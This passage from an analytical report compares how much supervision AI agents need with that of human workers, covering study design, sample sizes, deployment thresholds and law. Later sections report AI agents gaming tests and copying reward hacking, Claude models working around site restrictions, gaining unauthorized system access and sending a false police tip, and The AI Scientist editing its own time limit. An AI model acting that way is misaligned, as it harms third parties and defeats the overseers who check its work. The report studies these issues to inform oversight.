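| Hospital doctors | 8.9% | Errors that pharmacists found | Medication orders | Dornan and colleagues |
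| Contract lawyers | 20% to 28% | Decisions later reviewers would change | Documents | Roitblat and colleagues |
| Developers | 47% | Requests revised or not merged | Pull requests | Watanabe and colleagues |
| Developers using Claude Code | 54% | Requests revised or not merged | Pull requests | Watanabe and colleagues |
| Two clinical audit agents | 29.6% and 39.2% | Cases sent to a clinician | Cases | Chatrath and colleagues |
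| Claude Code | 5% to 9% | Turns the user interrupted | Turns | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | 45.7% | Turns followed by pushback | Turns | Baumann and colleagues |
| OpenAI's agents | Over 50% | Tasks with at least one intervention | Successful tasks of four to eight hours | OpenAI |

Only the two pull request figures are closely comparable, because the same developers submitted both kinds of request to the same projects. Even for these figures, the record doesn't include the time developers spent directing Claude Code.

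The first three rows are all ratios of hours, but the hours cover different activities. The employers' hours probably leave out routine review, while the 27% for AI models covers only review. These figures therefore can't show that AI models need nearly twice as much supervision as new employees, because they compare time spent reviewing AI models' work with time spent training new employees.

Correction rates depend on the size of each piece of work. If every hour of work has a 10% chance of containing something that needs correcting, one-hour tasks have a correction rate of 10% and eight-hour tasks have a rate of 57%, although the work is equally good. Writing a prescription takes far less time than most pull requests, so we can't conclude from 8.9% and 54% that doctors need less correction than Claude Code.

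The human records have no equivalent of a turn. To convert interruptions into hours, we would need to know how long each one takes and how much work the agent does per turn. If an interruption takes two minutes, interrupting 5% of turns adds one percentage point to the supervision ratio when the average turn does ten minutes' worth of human work, and five points when it does two minutes' worth.

### The missing study

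No published study seems to have given people and agents the same delegated tasks and recorded how many minutes a supervisor spent on each.

The closest comparison is probably a leadership experiment in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025), where 249 people each led six teams of people and six teams of AI agents. About half started with people and half with agents. Each team had three followers, who held private clues to a puzzle, such as why a machine had broken down. The leader questioned them and gave the final answer. The two kinds of team had different but equally hard puzzles. Weidmann and colleagues counted words, questions and turns in the conversation, but did not time the supervision. The followers only passed on information, so leaders had no finished work to review.

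Leaders who did well with people also tended to do well with agents. The correlation was 0.81 after correcting for measurement error, which suggests that a study could use the same supervisors for both people and agents.

Other experiments include both people and agents but no supervisor. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents took 88.3% less time than people on tasks that both completed, but this excludes any time needed to check the results. In the study by Barres and colleagues, the 54 professionals who did the same workdays as the agents had simulated colleagues, so there was no real supervisor whose time could be measured. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people either a human or an AI teammate for making advertisements, but the teammates worked as partners.

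Studies of people supervising agents tend not to include people supervising human workers. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment that Alibaba ran with 647 customer service workers. Some supervised an AI system's chats while the others answered customers themselves, so nobody supervised a person. VentureBeat's *Upwork study shows AI agents excel with human partners but fail* reports that expert freelancers spent about 20 minutes on each round of feedback to an agent, but gives no matching figure for feedback to a person.

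### Choosing the tasks and the people

A company could run the missing study on its own work. It should pick tasks at random from everything its staff delegated in the past few months. This would test oversight on real work, whereas most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, as Dhanorkar and colleagues point out. The company should keep tasks with incomplete instructions, which the tests on Upwork jobs left out. Each task should go to both a person and an agent, so that neither gets easier work.

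The comparison should use the people who would otherwise do the work. If either new hires or experienced staff might do it, the study should measure them separately, since an average of the two would describe neither. Outside contractors would be a poor substitute for staff, since METR's contractors took far longer than its maintainers on the same problems.

People and agents should get the same background material. Barres and colleagues provided a folder of what anyone new to the job would receive, such as the firm's handbook and notes on current work. For everything they graded, they noted where in the simulated workplace the worker could have learned what was expected. A company could do the same to decide whether a mistake was the worker's fault or due to a gap in the briefing.

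The company also has to decide whether the people may use AI tools. A ban would make the comparison cleaner, but the baseline might then describe a way the company's staff no longer work.

### Identical briefs and hidden authors

The supervisor should write the brief first. A random draw then assigns either the person's or the agent's version to that supervisor, and the other to a colleague. This way, supervisors can't write longer instructions for agents just because they expect agents to need them.

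However, identical briefs hide any difference in how much briefing people and agents need. An agent may have to be told things that a colleague would take for granted. Timing the questions and clarifications that follow the brief would capture part of this difference. To capture the rest, the company could run a second round in which supervisors know whether they are briefing a person or an agent and can brief as they like.

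Supervisors should receive all finished work without names and through the same channel. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR sent patches to maintainers in waves, none of which contained two solutions to the same problem. It also deleted debugging files from the agents' patches, because nobody had told the agents to remove them. Researchers studying supervision should time this cleanup, since the supervisor would normally have to do it.

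The company would also need to delay delivering the agents' work, because supervisors would know that a report finished in four minutes came from an agent. At the end, supervisors should guess whether a person or an agent did each piece. If they are right much more than half the time, they could tell the difference, and the company should treat the results as coming from supervisors who knew who did the work.

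### Logging events and minutes

The log should count events, such as questions, interventions and corrections, separately from the minutes the supervisor actively spends on them. *AI Agents as a Research Team* (2026), a case study in astronomy, did not separate computation, waiting and active human effort, so its elapsed time can't be turned into a supervision ratio. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked, which timing the whole session would count as monitoring. Supervisors could instead press a button whenever they start or stop supervising, and label what they were doing. Screen recordings of a few sessions would show how accurate these entries are.

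The log also needs to include work that doesn't look like supervision. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) reports about 80 hours of researchers' time on a ten-day project. Checking and interpreting results took 8 hours, while building and running the agents' software pipeline took 42. Some of those 42 hours were probably ordinary engineering, but a log limited to review would miss all of them. *Work Agents* (2026) proposes comparing accepted work with the total effort of specification, supervision, correction and integration. Integration means fitting the finished work into everything around it, and the log could count it under correction.

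Some of the supervision may come from other agents. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers handed over review more than any other supervisory task. In three X-ray experiments described in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), the person on the team detected only 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' recorded errors. The time people spend setting up agents as reviewers counts as supervision. The same agents should also review the human workers' output, or the supervisor will have more help with one group than the other.

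### Following work until and after acceptance

METR suggests that a future study compare how long people and agents take to produce a finished patch. Researchers should likewise log supervision until the supervisor accepts the work or takes it over. If the supervisor takes over, the time they spend finishing the work should count as correction. Stopping at the first draft would favour workers who start well but respond badly to feedback.

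Some errors will surface only after the work is accepted, but counting later fixes can mislead. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that developers at one company were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of an AI-written pull request than after their other pull requests. They were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which defects in the earlier code wouldn't explain. They seem to have been busier in general, so the extra fixes are weak evidence of worse code.

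Planted errors allow a more direct estimate of how many errors supervisors miss. Suppose supervisors catch 40% of the planted errors and also find 30 real ones. If real errors are as hard to find as planted ones, there were about 75 real errors, and supervisors missed 45. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed between 8% and 75% of planted defects, depending on the task.

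The company should therefore copy its planted errors from real mistakes by both people and agents, and put both kinds of error in each group's work. With 50 planted errors per group, a catch rate of 40% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Corrections of planted errors shouldn't count toward the correction rate. Before the work takes effect, someone has to remove any planted errors that supervisors missed.

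### Repeating tasks

Each person and agent should do a series of similar tasks and get feedback after each one. The company can then see whether the twentieth task takes less supervision than the first. Supervisors improve with practice too, so they should receive people's and agents' work in mixed order. An agent should be allowed to keep notes between tasks only if it would do so in normal use.

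Agents should also attempt some tasks several times from scratch. The best agent tested by Barres and colleagues solved 84.0% of tasks at least once in three runs, but only 50.0% in all three. One good run would therefore have given a supervisor little reason to skip the next review.

### How many tasks

Suppose the company wants to tell a correction rate of 15% from one of 25%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference if it exists, which is called the power. It also accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The standard formula for the number of tasks in each group is

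n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. The part in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance, and here it is 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.315. The squared difference between the rates is (0.25 − 0.15)² = 0.01. The required sample is therefore (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.315 ÷ 0.01 = 247, or about 250 tasks per group.

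The formula assumes that every result is independent, but a strict supervisor sends back more of everything. Twenty decisions by one supervisor therefore provide less information than 20 decisions by different supervisors. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation that comes from differences between supervisors. To allow for it, we multiply the number of tasks by

1 + (tasks per supervisor − 1) × intraclass correlation

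With 20 tasks per supervisor and a correlation of 0.05, the required sample size is multiplied by 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. Each group then needs about 490 tasks and about 25 supervisors.

A study could need far fewer tasks if every supervisor reviewed ten done by people and ten done by agents. A strict supervisor would raise the correction rates for both groups, so most of the effect would cancel out in the comparison. About 250 tasks per group and 25 supervisors in total might then be enough, unless supervisors vary a lot in how much stricter they are with agents.

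The correlation of 0.05 is only an assumption. In the experiment by Weidmann and colleagues, a leader one standard deviation better than average raised a team's score by about 0.65 standard deviations. Differences between leaders therefore accounted for about 0.65², or 42%, of the variation in scores. With separate supervisors for each group, a correlation of 0.4 would raise the number of tasks needed to about 2,150 per group. The correlation for corrections is probably lower, because those leaders had to solve the puzzles themselves, but the company should measure it in a pilot.

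A company that wants to show that an agent needs *no more* correction than a person faces a different calculation. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a very small study would rarely find one. The company has to choose a margin, such as five percentage points, and rule out anything larger. If both true rates are 15%, this takes about 630 tasks per group before allowing for differences between supervisors. (Only one direction matters here, so 1.64 replaces 1.96.)

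The number of tasks needed to compare supervision time has to be calculated separately. If about a third of tasks take more than 2.7 times the typical supervision time or less than 1/2.7 of it, detecting a 25% difference requires roughly 315 tasks per group, again before that allowance.

The human half would probably cost more. Weidmann and colleagues spent $114 per participant on the version with human followers and $23 on the one with AI followers. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should test how well people and AI systems work together, including how much communication and mental effort this takes. To limit the cost, they would use simulated people for early tests and real ones for systems close to deployment. They warn that simulated people probably show too little fatigue and bias, which are likely major reasons real supervisors miss errors.

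### What the reporting standards leave out

Published advice on human baselines covers the people doing the tasks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report how much time participants had, what resources they could use, how they were motivated and how long a typical question took. It refers readers to Wei and colleagues (2025) for further guidance, and cites their advice to choose the number of participants with a power calculation and their warning that a test shortened for people may no longer be comparable with the AI version.

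*STREAM* has no item on supervision. This makes sense for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, in which participants answer questions on their own, but a baseline for delegated work needs more:

| What *STREAM* asks for | What a supervision baseline should add |
|---|---|
| Number of participants, qualifications and recruitment | The same for supervisors, and how well they knew the workers |
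| Results with a measure of uncertainty | Active minutes for each part of the burden, correction rate and share of planted errors caught |
| Differences between the human and AI tests | Differences in briefing, and whether supervisors knew who did the work |
| Time, resources and incentives | What supervisors had to check, and how they were paid |

Developers often leave out basic details. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 benchmark reports and found that 49 had a human baseline, but only one of those gave a time limit. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI developers' reports with *STREAM* and found many details reported inconsistently and a few missing from all three.

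### When supervisors treat people and agents differently

The hardest problem is that supervisors may watch an agent more or less closely than a person for reasons unrelated to the work. In projects with pull requests from both people and agents, Duma and colleagues found that 25% of human requests were reviewed only by people, compared with 8% of agent requests. When developers surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) ranked eight review activities by how much time they took, writing feedback ranked almost a full place lower for AI-written code than for human code. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most participants who had to oversee an AI system's grading began by grading all the tests themselves, which they might not have done with a human assistant's grading.

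Some differences in how leaders treat people and agents are useful. Weidmann and colleagues found that teams of people did better when their leader used more positive language, but the link was weaker for teams of agents. Time spent encouraging a colleague is still part of the burden, but cutting it could make the colleague's work worse.

Hiding the author removes the problem from the review of finished work, but not from briefing or monitoring, and it can't show how supervisors will behave once they know. The company could therefore also tell supervisors who did each piece, but give the wrong answer half the time. (It would need their general consent to being misled, and would have to tell them afterwards.) With invented figures, the average minutes of review might be:

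| | Supervisor believes a person did it | Supervisor believes an agent did it |
|---|---|---|
| A person did it | 12 | 18 |
| An agent did it | 14 | 20 |

In normal use, the company would see 12 minutes of supervision for people and 20 for agents. Of the eight extra minutes, six come from the supervisor's belief and two from the work. Better agents might remove those two minutes, but the other six would remain until supervisors changed their habits.

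To find out how much review time the work needs, rather than how much supervisors choose to spend, the company could randomly assign review times of, say, 5, 10 or 20 minutes and count the planted errors that supervisors catch. Under Lijo's search model, catching 80% of errors takes 1.6 times the average time needed to find one. If that average is 5 minutes for people's work and 7 for agents', the reviews need about 8 and 11 minutes. The company could then compare people and agents at the same level of safety, regardless of how much its supervisors trust either.

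## What human-comparable supervision would justify in deployment

Suppose a company has run such a comparison and will deploy its agent if it needs "no more supervision than a person would need". This condition has at least three possible meanings:

- Equal correction rate: the supervisor changes or sends back the agent's work no more often than a person's.
- Equal supervision ratio: the supervisor spends no more time on each hour's worth of work.
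- Equal remaining harm: the errors that escape the supervisor do no more damage.

An agent can meet two of these conditions and fail the third. In this invented example, each worker does 100 one-hour tasks and the supervisor reviews every task. Briefing and answering questions take no time.

| Worker | Tasks corrected | Minutes per review | Minutes per correction | Supervision ratio | Hours lost later to escaped errors |
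|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10 | 6 | 30 | 15% | 10 |
| Wordy agent | 6 | 15 | 30 | 28% | 10 |
| Untidy agent | 30 | 6 | 6 | 13% | 10 |
| Plausible agent | 8 | 6 | 30 | 14% | 60 |

The wordy agent makes few mistakes, but its reports take a long time to check. The untidy agent needs correcting three times as often as the person does, but mostly for slips that take minutes to fix. The plausible agent would pass any test based on the supervisor's records, because its worst errors look right and nobody finds them until later. The supervisor's hours plus the hours lost later total 25 for the person, 38 for the wordy agent, 23 for the untidy agent and 74 for the plausible agent. Only the untidy agent takes fewer total hours than the person, even though it fails on correction rate.

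The correction rate is therefore the weakest of the three as a condition for deployment, though it helps explain how supervision time is spent. Deployment should require both of the other conditions, because a supervisor can meet the harm condition alone by redoing all the work, or the ratio condition alone by never checking it.

An agent that meets all three conditions has shown only that it can work under the supervision a person gets. If that person is a new hire whose manager reads all their work, the manager should read all the agent's work too.

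### How doctors in training earn independence

Medical schools and hospitals already base a trainee's independence on how much supervision the trainee needs. In 2005 the Dutch education researcher Olle ten Cate proposed dividing a doctor's job into activities, such as admitting a patient, that a supervisor could hand over one at a time. Training programmes now commonly rate trainees on a five-level scale for each activity. The right-hand column is a suggested equivalent for AI agents.

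| Level | What the trainee may do | Possible equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch | Work on copies of real cases, with nobody using the results |
| 2 | Act with a supervisor in the room | Act only after a person approves each step |
| 3 | Act with a supervisor quickly available | Act alone, with a person on call who reviews the work later |
| 4 | Act without supervision | Act alone, with only the checks that qualified staff get |
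| 5 | Supervise others | Review the work of other agents |

Supervisors make informal decisions of this kind every day, such as letting a trainee start a procedure alone. To set a formal level, a committee typically looks at evidence from several supervisors, including direct observation, discussions of past cases and feedback from colleagues. Skill alone isn't enough, and Ten Cate and his colleague Carrie Chen also list integrity, reliability, initiative and humility, which includes knowing one's limits and asking for help. The flagging worker and the silent worker both get 90 tasks in 100 right, but only the flagging worker has humility in this sense.

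Companies could copy the practice of setting the level of supervision separately for each activity. OpenAI estimated that from August to mid-October 2026 its agents succeeded without human intervention in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). A single level of supervision for all "research work" would be too strict for monitoring the runs or too lenient for writing the code.

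A trainee who reaches level 4 remains the same person, but a company may replace the model behind its agent overnight. The new model may be better on average but worse at one activity, so the company should at least repeat the tests for the agent's riskiest activities before letting the agent keep its level.

### What the law requires

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to the harm condition. It requires the government to set out safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. A company could likewise compare its agent with a competent employee rather than an average one.

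Under the Act, a vehicle counts as driving itself only if nobody is monitoring it, ready to step in immediately. The standard therefore applies to harm without that kind of supervision, so meeting it takes a lot of evidence. Britain has roughly five road deaths per billion miles driven. By the rule that divides three by the target rate, a fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher.

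The European Union's AI Act takes almost the opposite approach. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems but doesn't compare them with people. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to notice anomalies, guard against trusting the system too much, and override or reverse its outputs, among other things. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. But the article sets no general number of hours, review rate or limit on how many systems one person may oversee. Its closest thing to a numerical standard is a rule that at least two people must confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them.

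Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, gives a date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the law's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that the 2026 amendment postponed the rules for the Annex III uses by 16 months but left the oversight duty unchanged. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mostly bought time.

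Technical standards might eventually give more detail on how much oversight is enough. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. By October 2026, however, the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, and it covered quality management.

None of these rules uses a supervision ratio. A company that adopted one as its deployment threshold would be setting its own standard and would still have to meet any legal standards that apply.

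### The effect of volume

By the span-of-control formula, a full-time supervisor can cover 6.7 workers at a supervision ratio of 15%, so a company needs three supervisors for 20 employees. If agents let the company do as much work as 200 employees would, it would need 30 supervisors at the same ratio. The agents need no more supervision than people do for the same amount of work, but the company may not have 27 more people who can supervise the work.

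In September 2026, OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. If each agent-workday contained a day's worth of human work, a 15% supervision ratio would require 3.1 × 0.15 = 0.465 days of supervision per human workday, or almost half of the average researcher's day.

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays measures how long its agents ran, not how much they got done. An agent can run for an hour and produce nothing, or finish a day's work in that time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure means 24.8 hours of running time for every eight-hour human day, added up across agents that may run at the same time, including agents that other agents started. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, instead describes it as more than three days of "research output".

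The supervision required depends on which of these is more typical. If an hour of running time produces 15 minutes' worth of human work, supervision at a 15% ratio takes up 12% of the researchers' day. If it produces two hours' worth, supervision takes up 93%. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* found that agents were about eight and a half times as fast as people on tasks both completed. At that speed, each researcher would need to do about four days' worth of supervision every day, so either OpenAI's agents produce much less usable work per hour than that, or its researchers supervise them at a ratio well below 15%.

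Usage also varies widely around the average. In August the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices, while the 90th percentile was over $7,000. A researcher who ran ten agent-workdays a day, each worth a day of human work, could fit the supervision into half a day only at a supervision ratio of 5% or less. The median reached $2,400 a day in October, EconoTimes reports. OpenAI warns that part of the growth can come from researchers moving to more expensive models, so running time may not have quadrupled. If it had only doubled, the 47% would have become 93%.

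An agent with the same rate of escaped errors as a person does ten times as much damage if it does ten times as much work. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the benefits grow in proportion. Ten times as many useful bug fixes may well be worth ten times as many mistakes, but the customers harmed by the mistakes may not be the ones who benefit from the fixes. A company should therefore limit total harm as well as harm per task, and check both when usage grows.

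### Copies that make the same mistake

A threshold based on average error rates is the same for 100 copies of an agent as for 100 employees, even if the copies tend to fail together. Suppose each employee has an independent 1% chance of getting a task wrong. If all 100 do the task once, the company can expect one error, and more than five would be very unusual. If the copies share a flaw that appears on 1% of days, they also average one error per 100 tasks, but all 100 get the task wrong on the days the flaw appears.

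Sampling is more likely to turn up a flaw shared by every piece of work than a flaw in just one. A supervisor who checks ten pieces out of 100 has only a 10% chance of seeing a single bad one, but is certain to see one if every piece is bad. However, a supervisor who misses the error in one piece will probably miss it in the other nine. When copies of the same agent do the work, having different people check it in different ways therefore matters more than checking a lot of it.

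Agents can also pick up bad habits from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents' programming problems included a faulty test that correct code couldn't pass, and the instructions forbade writing code just to get past it. Among agents that could see that a teammate had broken this rule and that the system had accepted the result, 94% broke it too, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work.

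In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheating solutions, but the rejected code stayed in the team's shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it there still cheated. Rejecting bad work may therefore not be enough for a human supervisor. Someone also has to remove it from wherever other agents might read it or warn them about it, and the supervision ratio should include that time. Warnings seem worth the time. In another experiment, one cheating agent led 61 of 80 others to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning from an honest agent, and two after a second.

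People also copy rule-breaking that others seem to get away with, and Vaid based the prediction on research about this. But the experiments had no human group, so they can't show that agents are worse than people. Agents also don't all behave alike. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Companies can also replace an agent with a fresh copy, a remedy they don't have for people. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, 39% cheated.

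An agent that passes a test alone may fail in a team, so a company should test its agents with the same number of copies and the same shared records that they will use in real work.

### Rare but serious acts

An agent might need less supervision than a person in an ordinary week and still do something once a year that no employee would do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by government agencies. For example, it submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have and worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while making up and carrying out example tasks for randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits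 a false tip* (2026).

Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. But if such acts occasionally did serious damage, they could outweigh the supervision time an agent saves on average. Suppose an agent has a supervision ratio of 10%, compared with 15% for a person, so it saves five hours of supervision per 100 hours of work. If one in every 10,000 one-hour tasks causes damage that takes 1,000 hours to put right, the expected loss is ten hours per 100 tasks, twice the saving. There is about a 95% chance that no such damage would occur in a trial of 500 tasks.

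The frequency of such acts is also hard to estimate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe, which gives a rate of one in 120 million. But an earlier search covered only the 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it found three of the four incidents, a rate of one in 47,000. For a company that gives its agent internet access, a rate based on transcripts where the agent had none would greatly understate the risk.

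More supervision is usually a poor remedy for events this rare, because people would have to watch thousands of harmless actions for each harmful one. Anthropic responded by removing the opportunity, cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Employers also limit opportunity when they require two signatures on a large payment, however honest their staff are.

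A human-comparable ratio can therefore justify giving an agent routine work, but not every permission that the person doing the work has. If a person needs access to the whole payments system to do a job that an agent could do with read-only access, the agent should get read-only access, even if both make equally few mistakes.

### Who pays for a mistake

Unlike agents, people have a licence and a reputation to lose. If this makes people more careful, the comparison already reflects it, because the agent has to match their lower error rate.

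Comparing how much supervision agents and people need leaves out who pays for the errors that supervision misses. Suppose an undetected error costs a company the equivalent of ten hours of work, and a contractor would have to repay eight of them. If the agent's developer repays nothing, the same error costs the company five times as much. The agent's rate of undetected errors would have to be one fifth of the contractor's to leave the company no worse off. The gap between an agent and an employee is usually smaller, since employers generally bear the cost of employees' honest mistakes.

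The blame may instead fall on the supervisor. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, warn that people who oversee agents can become "liability sponges", responsible for failures they had little chance of preventing. They recommend that companies assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to do it. If supervision takes 15% as long as the work itself, a supervisor with 20 agents that each do a human's daily work would have three days of supervision to do every day. Holding that supervisor responsible would give the company someone to blame without making the work safer.

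The Automated Vehicles Act requires each authorized vehicle to have a company that is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. The person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives while it is in control. An employer could adopt a similar rule by making supervisors responsible only for the checks the employer has given them time to do.

### When nobody steps in

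A supervisor who has stopped paying attention also stops intervening, so an agent can seem to reach the human standard without getting any better. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people lose the ability to oversee a system effectively when it rarely needs them, and Passi and Singh make a similar point about highly reliable agents. This worry seems realistic given Bastani and Cachon's result that the price of attention rises, and given that most participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed the hidden defects.

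Passi and Singh give an example from The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who looked only for finished experiments and requests for help would have seen nothing wrong.

The same doubt applies to OpenAI's figures. EconoTimes reports that in October agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These figures count only tasks that succeeded without help, so they are better evidence than a count of interventions alone. But OpenAI says researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise alone doesn't show that the agents improved.

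Planted errors can help show whether corrections fell because the agent improved or because the supervisor became less attentive. Suppose a supervisor used to correct ten tasks in 100 and now corrects five, while the share of planted errors the supervisor catches fell from 80% to 40%. The estimated number of real errors per 100 tasks is 12.5 in both periods (10 ÷ 0.8 and 5 ÷ 0.4). The agent is no better, and the supervisor now misses an estimated 7.5 errors instead of 2.5. A company should therefore accept a fall in corrections as progress only if the catch rate has not fallen too.

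### Cheap second attempts

The objections so far are reasons for a stricter threshold, but a human standard can also be too strict. When an employee's report is bad, the company has already paid for the hours. An agent can usually try again at much lower cost, and the supervisor can reject its failures without repairing them.

An agent can take less supervision than a person even if it fails four times as often. Suppose each review takes three minutes. A person gets 90% of tasks right, and the supervisor spends 30 minutes repairing each of the others, so supervision averages six minutes per task. An agent gets only 60% right, but the supervisor rejects the bad attempts and runs it again. If attempts are independent, each accepted task takes an average of 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 reviews, or five minutes.

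That calculation assumes a perfect reviewer. If the reviewer misses 30% of bad work, 3% of the person's tasks go out with an error. Of every 100 attempts by the agent, the reviewer accepts 60 good ones and 12 bad ones, so 17% of the accepted work is bad. Each extra attempt gives the reviewer another chance to miss an error. Cheap retries are a good reason to relax the limit on the correction rate, but not on remaining harm.

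Retries work best when a quick, reliable test can distinguish good work from bad. They help less when the agent fails for the same reason every time, and they may not be cheap, given median AI use of $2,400 per researcher per day.

### A low-stakes threshold: sorting requests

Suppose a company receives 1,000 internal IT requests a week, and a clerk decides which team should handle each one. This takes three minutes per request, or 50 hours a week. The clerk misdirects 5% of requests, and each mistake wastes ten minutes of someone's time. Supervising the clerk takes an hour a week, or 2% of the time the clerk spends on the work.

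Checking a request takes one minute and catches nine mistakes in ten, each of which then takes a minute to fix. If a missed mistake loses 10 minutes, checking every request saves time only when the error rate is above 1 ÷ (0.9 × (10 − 1)), or about 12%. The company could therefore rely on spot checks if the agent's error rate is below 10%, which leaves some margin below that threshold.

To test this, someone carefully checks 200 of the agent's decisions, which takes a little over three hours. If they find 12 or fewer mistakes, the company can be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below 10%. An agent as accurate as the clerk would pass about four times in five. After that, the supervisor checks 50 random requests a week, which takes 50 minutes and gives a ratio of 1.7%.

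This threshold would allow an agent that makes more mistakes than the clerk. At an 8% error rate, the agent would misdirect 30 more requests a week and waste five more hours, but free 50 hours of the clerk's time, so it would make little sense to require that it do no more harm than the clerk. The company should still check whose requests are misdirected, because an agent that always misreads requests from one office could meet the threshold and leave that office without IT support.

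### A high-stakes threshold: writing medication orders

Prescribing needs a different calculation. In the EQUIP study, pharmacists found serious or potentially lethal errors in about six per 1,000 orders by first-year doctors. If a test with planted errors showed that pharmacists catch 80% of such errors, the doctors' true rate would be 7.5 per 1,000, and pharmacists would miss 1.5 per 1,000. When an agent writes orders under the same checks, pharmacists should miss no more than 1.5 such errors per 1,000 orders.

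Making fewer errors than the doctors wouldn't be enough. If an agent made six serious errors per 1,000 orders, but they looked so convincing that pharmacists caught only 60%, 2.4 per 1,000 would get past them. The pharmacists would correct fewer of its serious errors, 3.6 per 1,000 instead of 6, so the hospital's usual records would make the agent look safer than the doctors.

The hospital therefore has to test both the agent and the people who check it. It could plant 200 serious errors in the agent's orders and 200 in the doctors', and remove any the pharmacists miss before they can reach a patient. If pharmacists catch 80% of each, the margin of error on the difference is about eight percentage points, so the true catch rate for the agent's errors could be as low as 72%. To keep escaped errors at or below 1.5 per 1,000 at that catch rate, the agent's own error rate must be no higher than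 1.5 ÷ 0.28, or about 5.4 per 1,000, so a limit of five per 1,000 would be reasonable.

To show that the agent meets this limit, independent experts could review 6,000 of its orders before anyone acts on them, and approve the agent if they find no more than 20 serious errors. An agent with a true rate of 2.5 serious errors per 1,000 orders would pass about nine times in ten. At five minutes per order, the review would take 500 hours, compared with a little over three hours for the IT requests. The calculation assumes that the experts find every serious error and that errors are independent, so the orders should cover many drugs, wards and types of patient. The hospital should also block the agent from ordering the most dangerous drugs, since the 6,000 orders may include only a few of those.

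An agent that passed could write orders under the same pharmacist checks as a first-year doctor. To work without those checks, it would have to make no more than 1.5 serious errors per 1,000 orders, and showing that would take at least 2,000 orders in a row without one. Even an agent that averaged one such error per 2,000 orders would fail this test more often than it passed.
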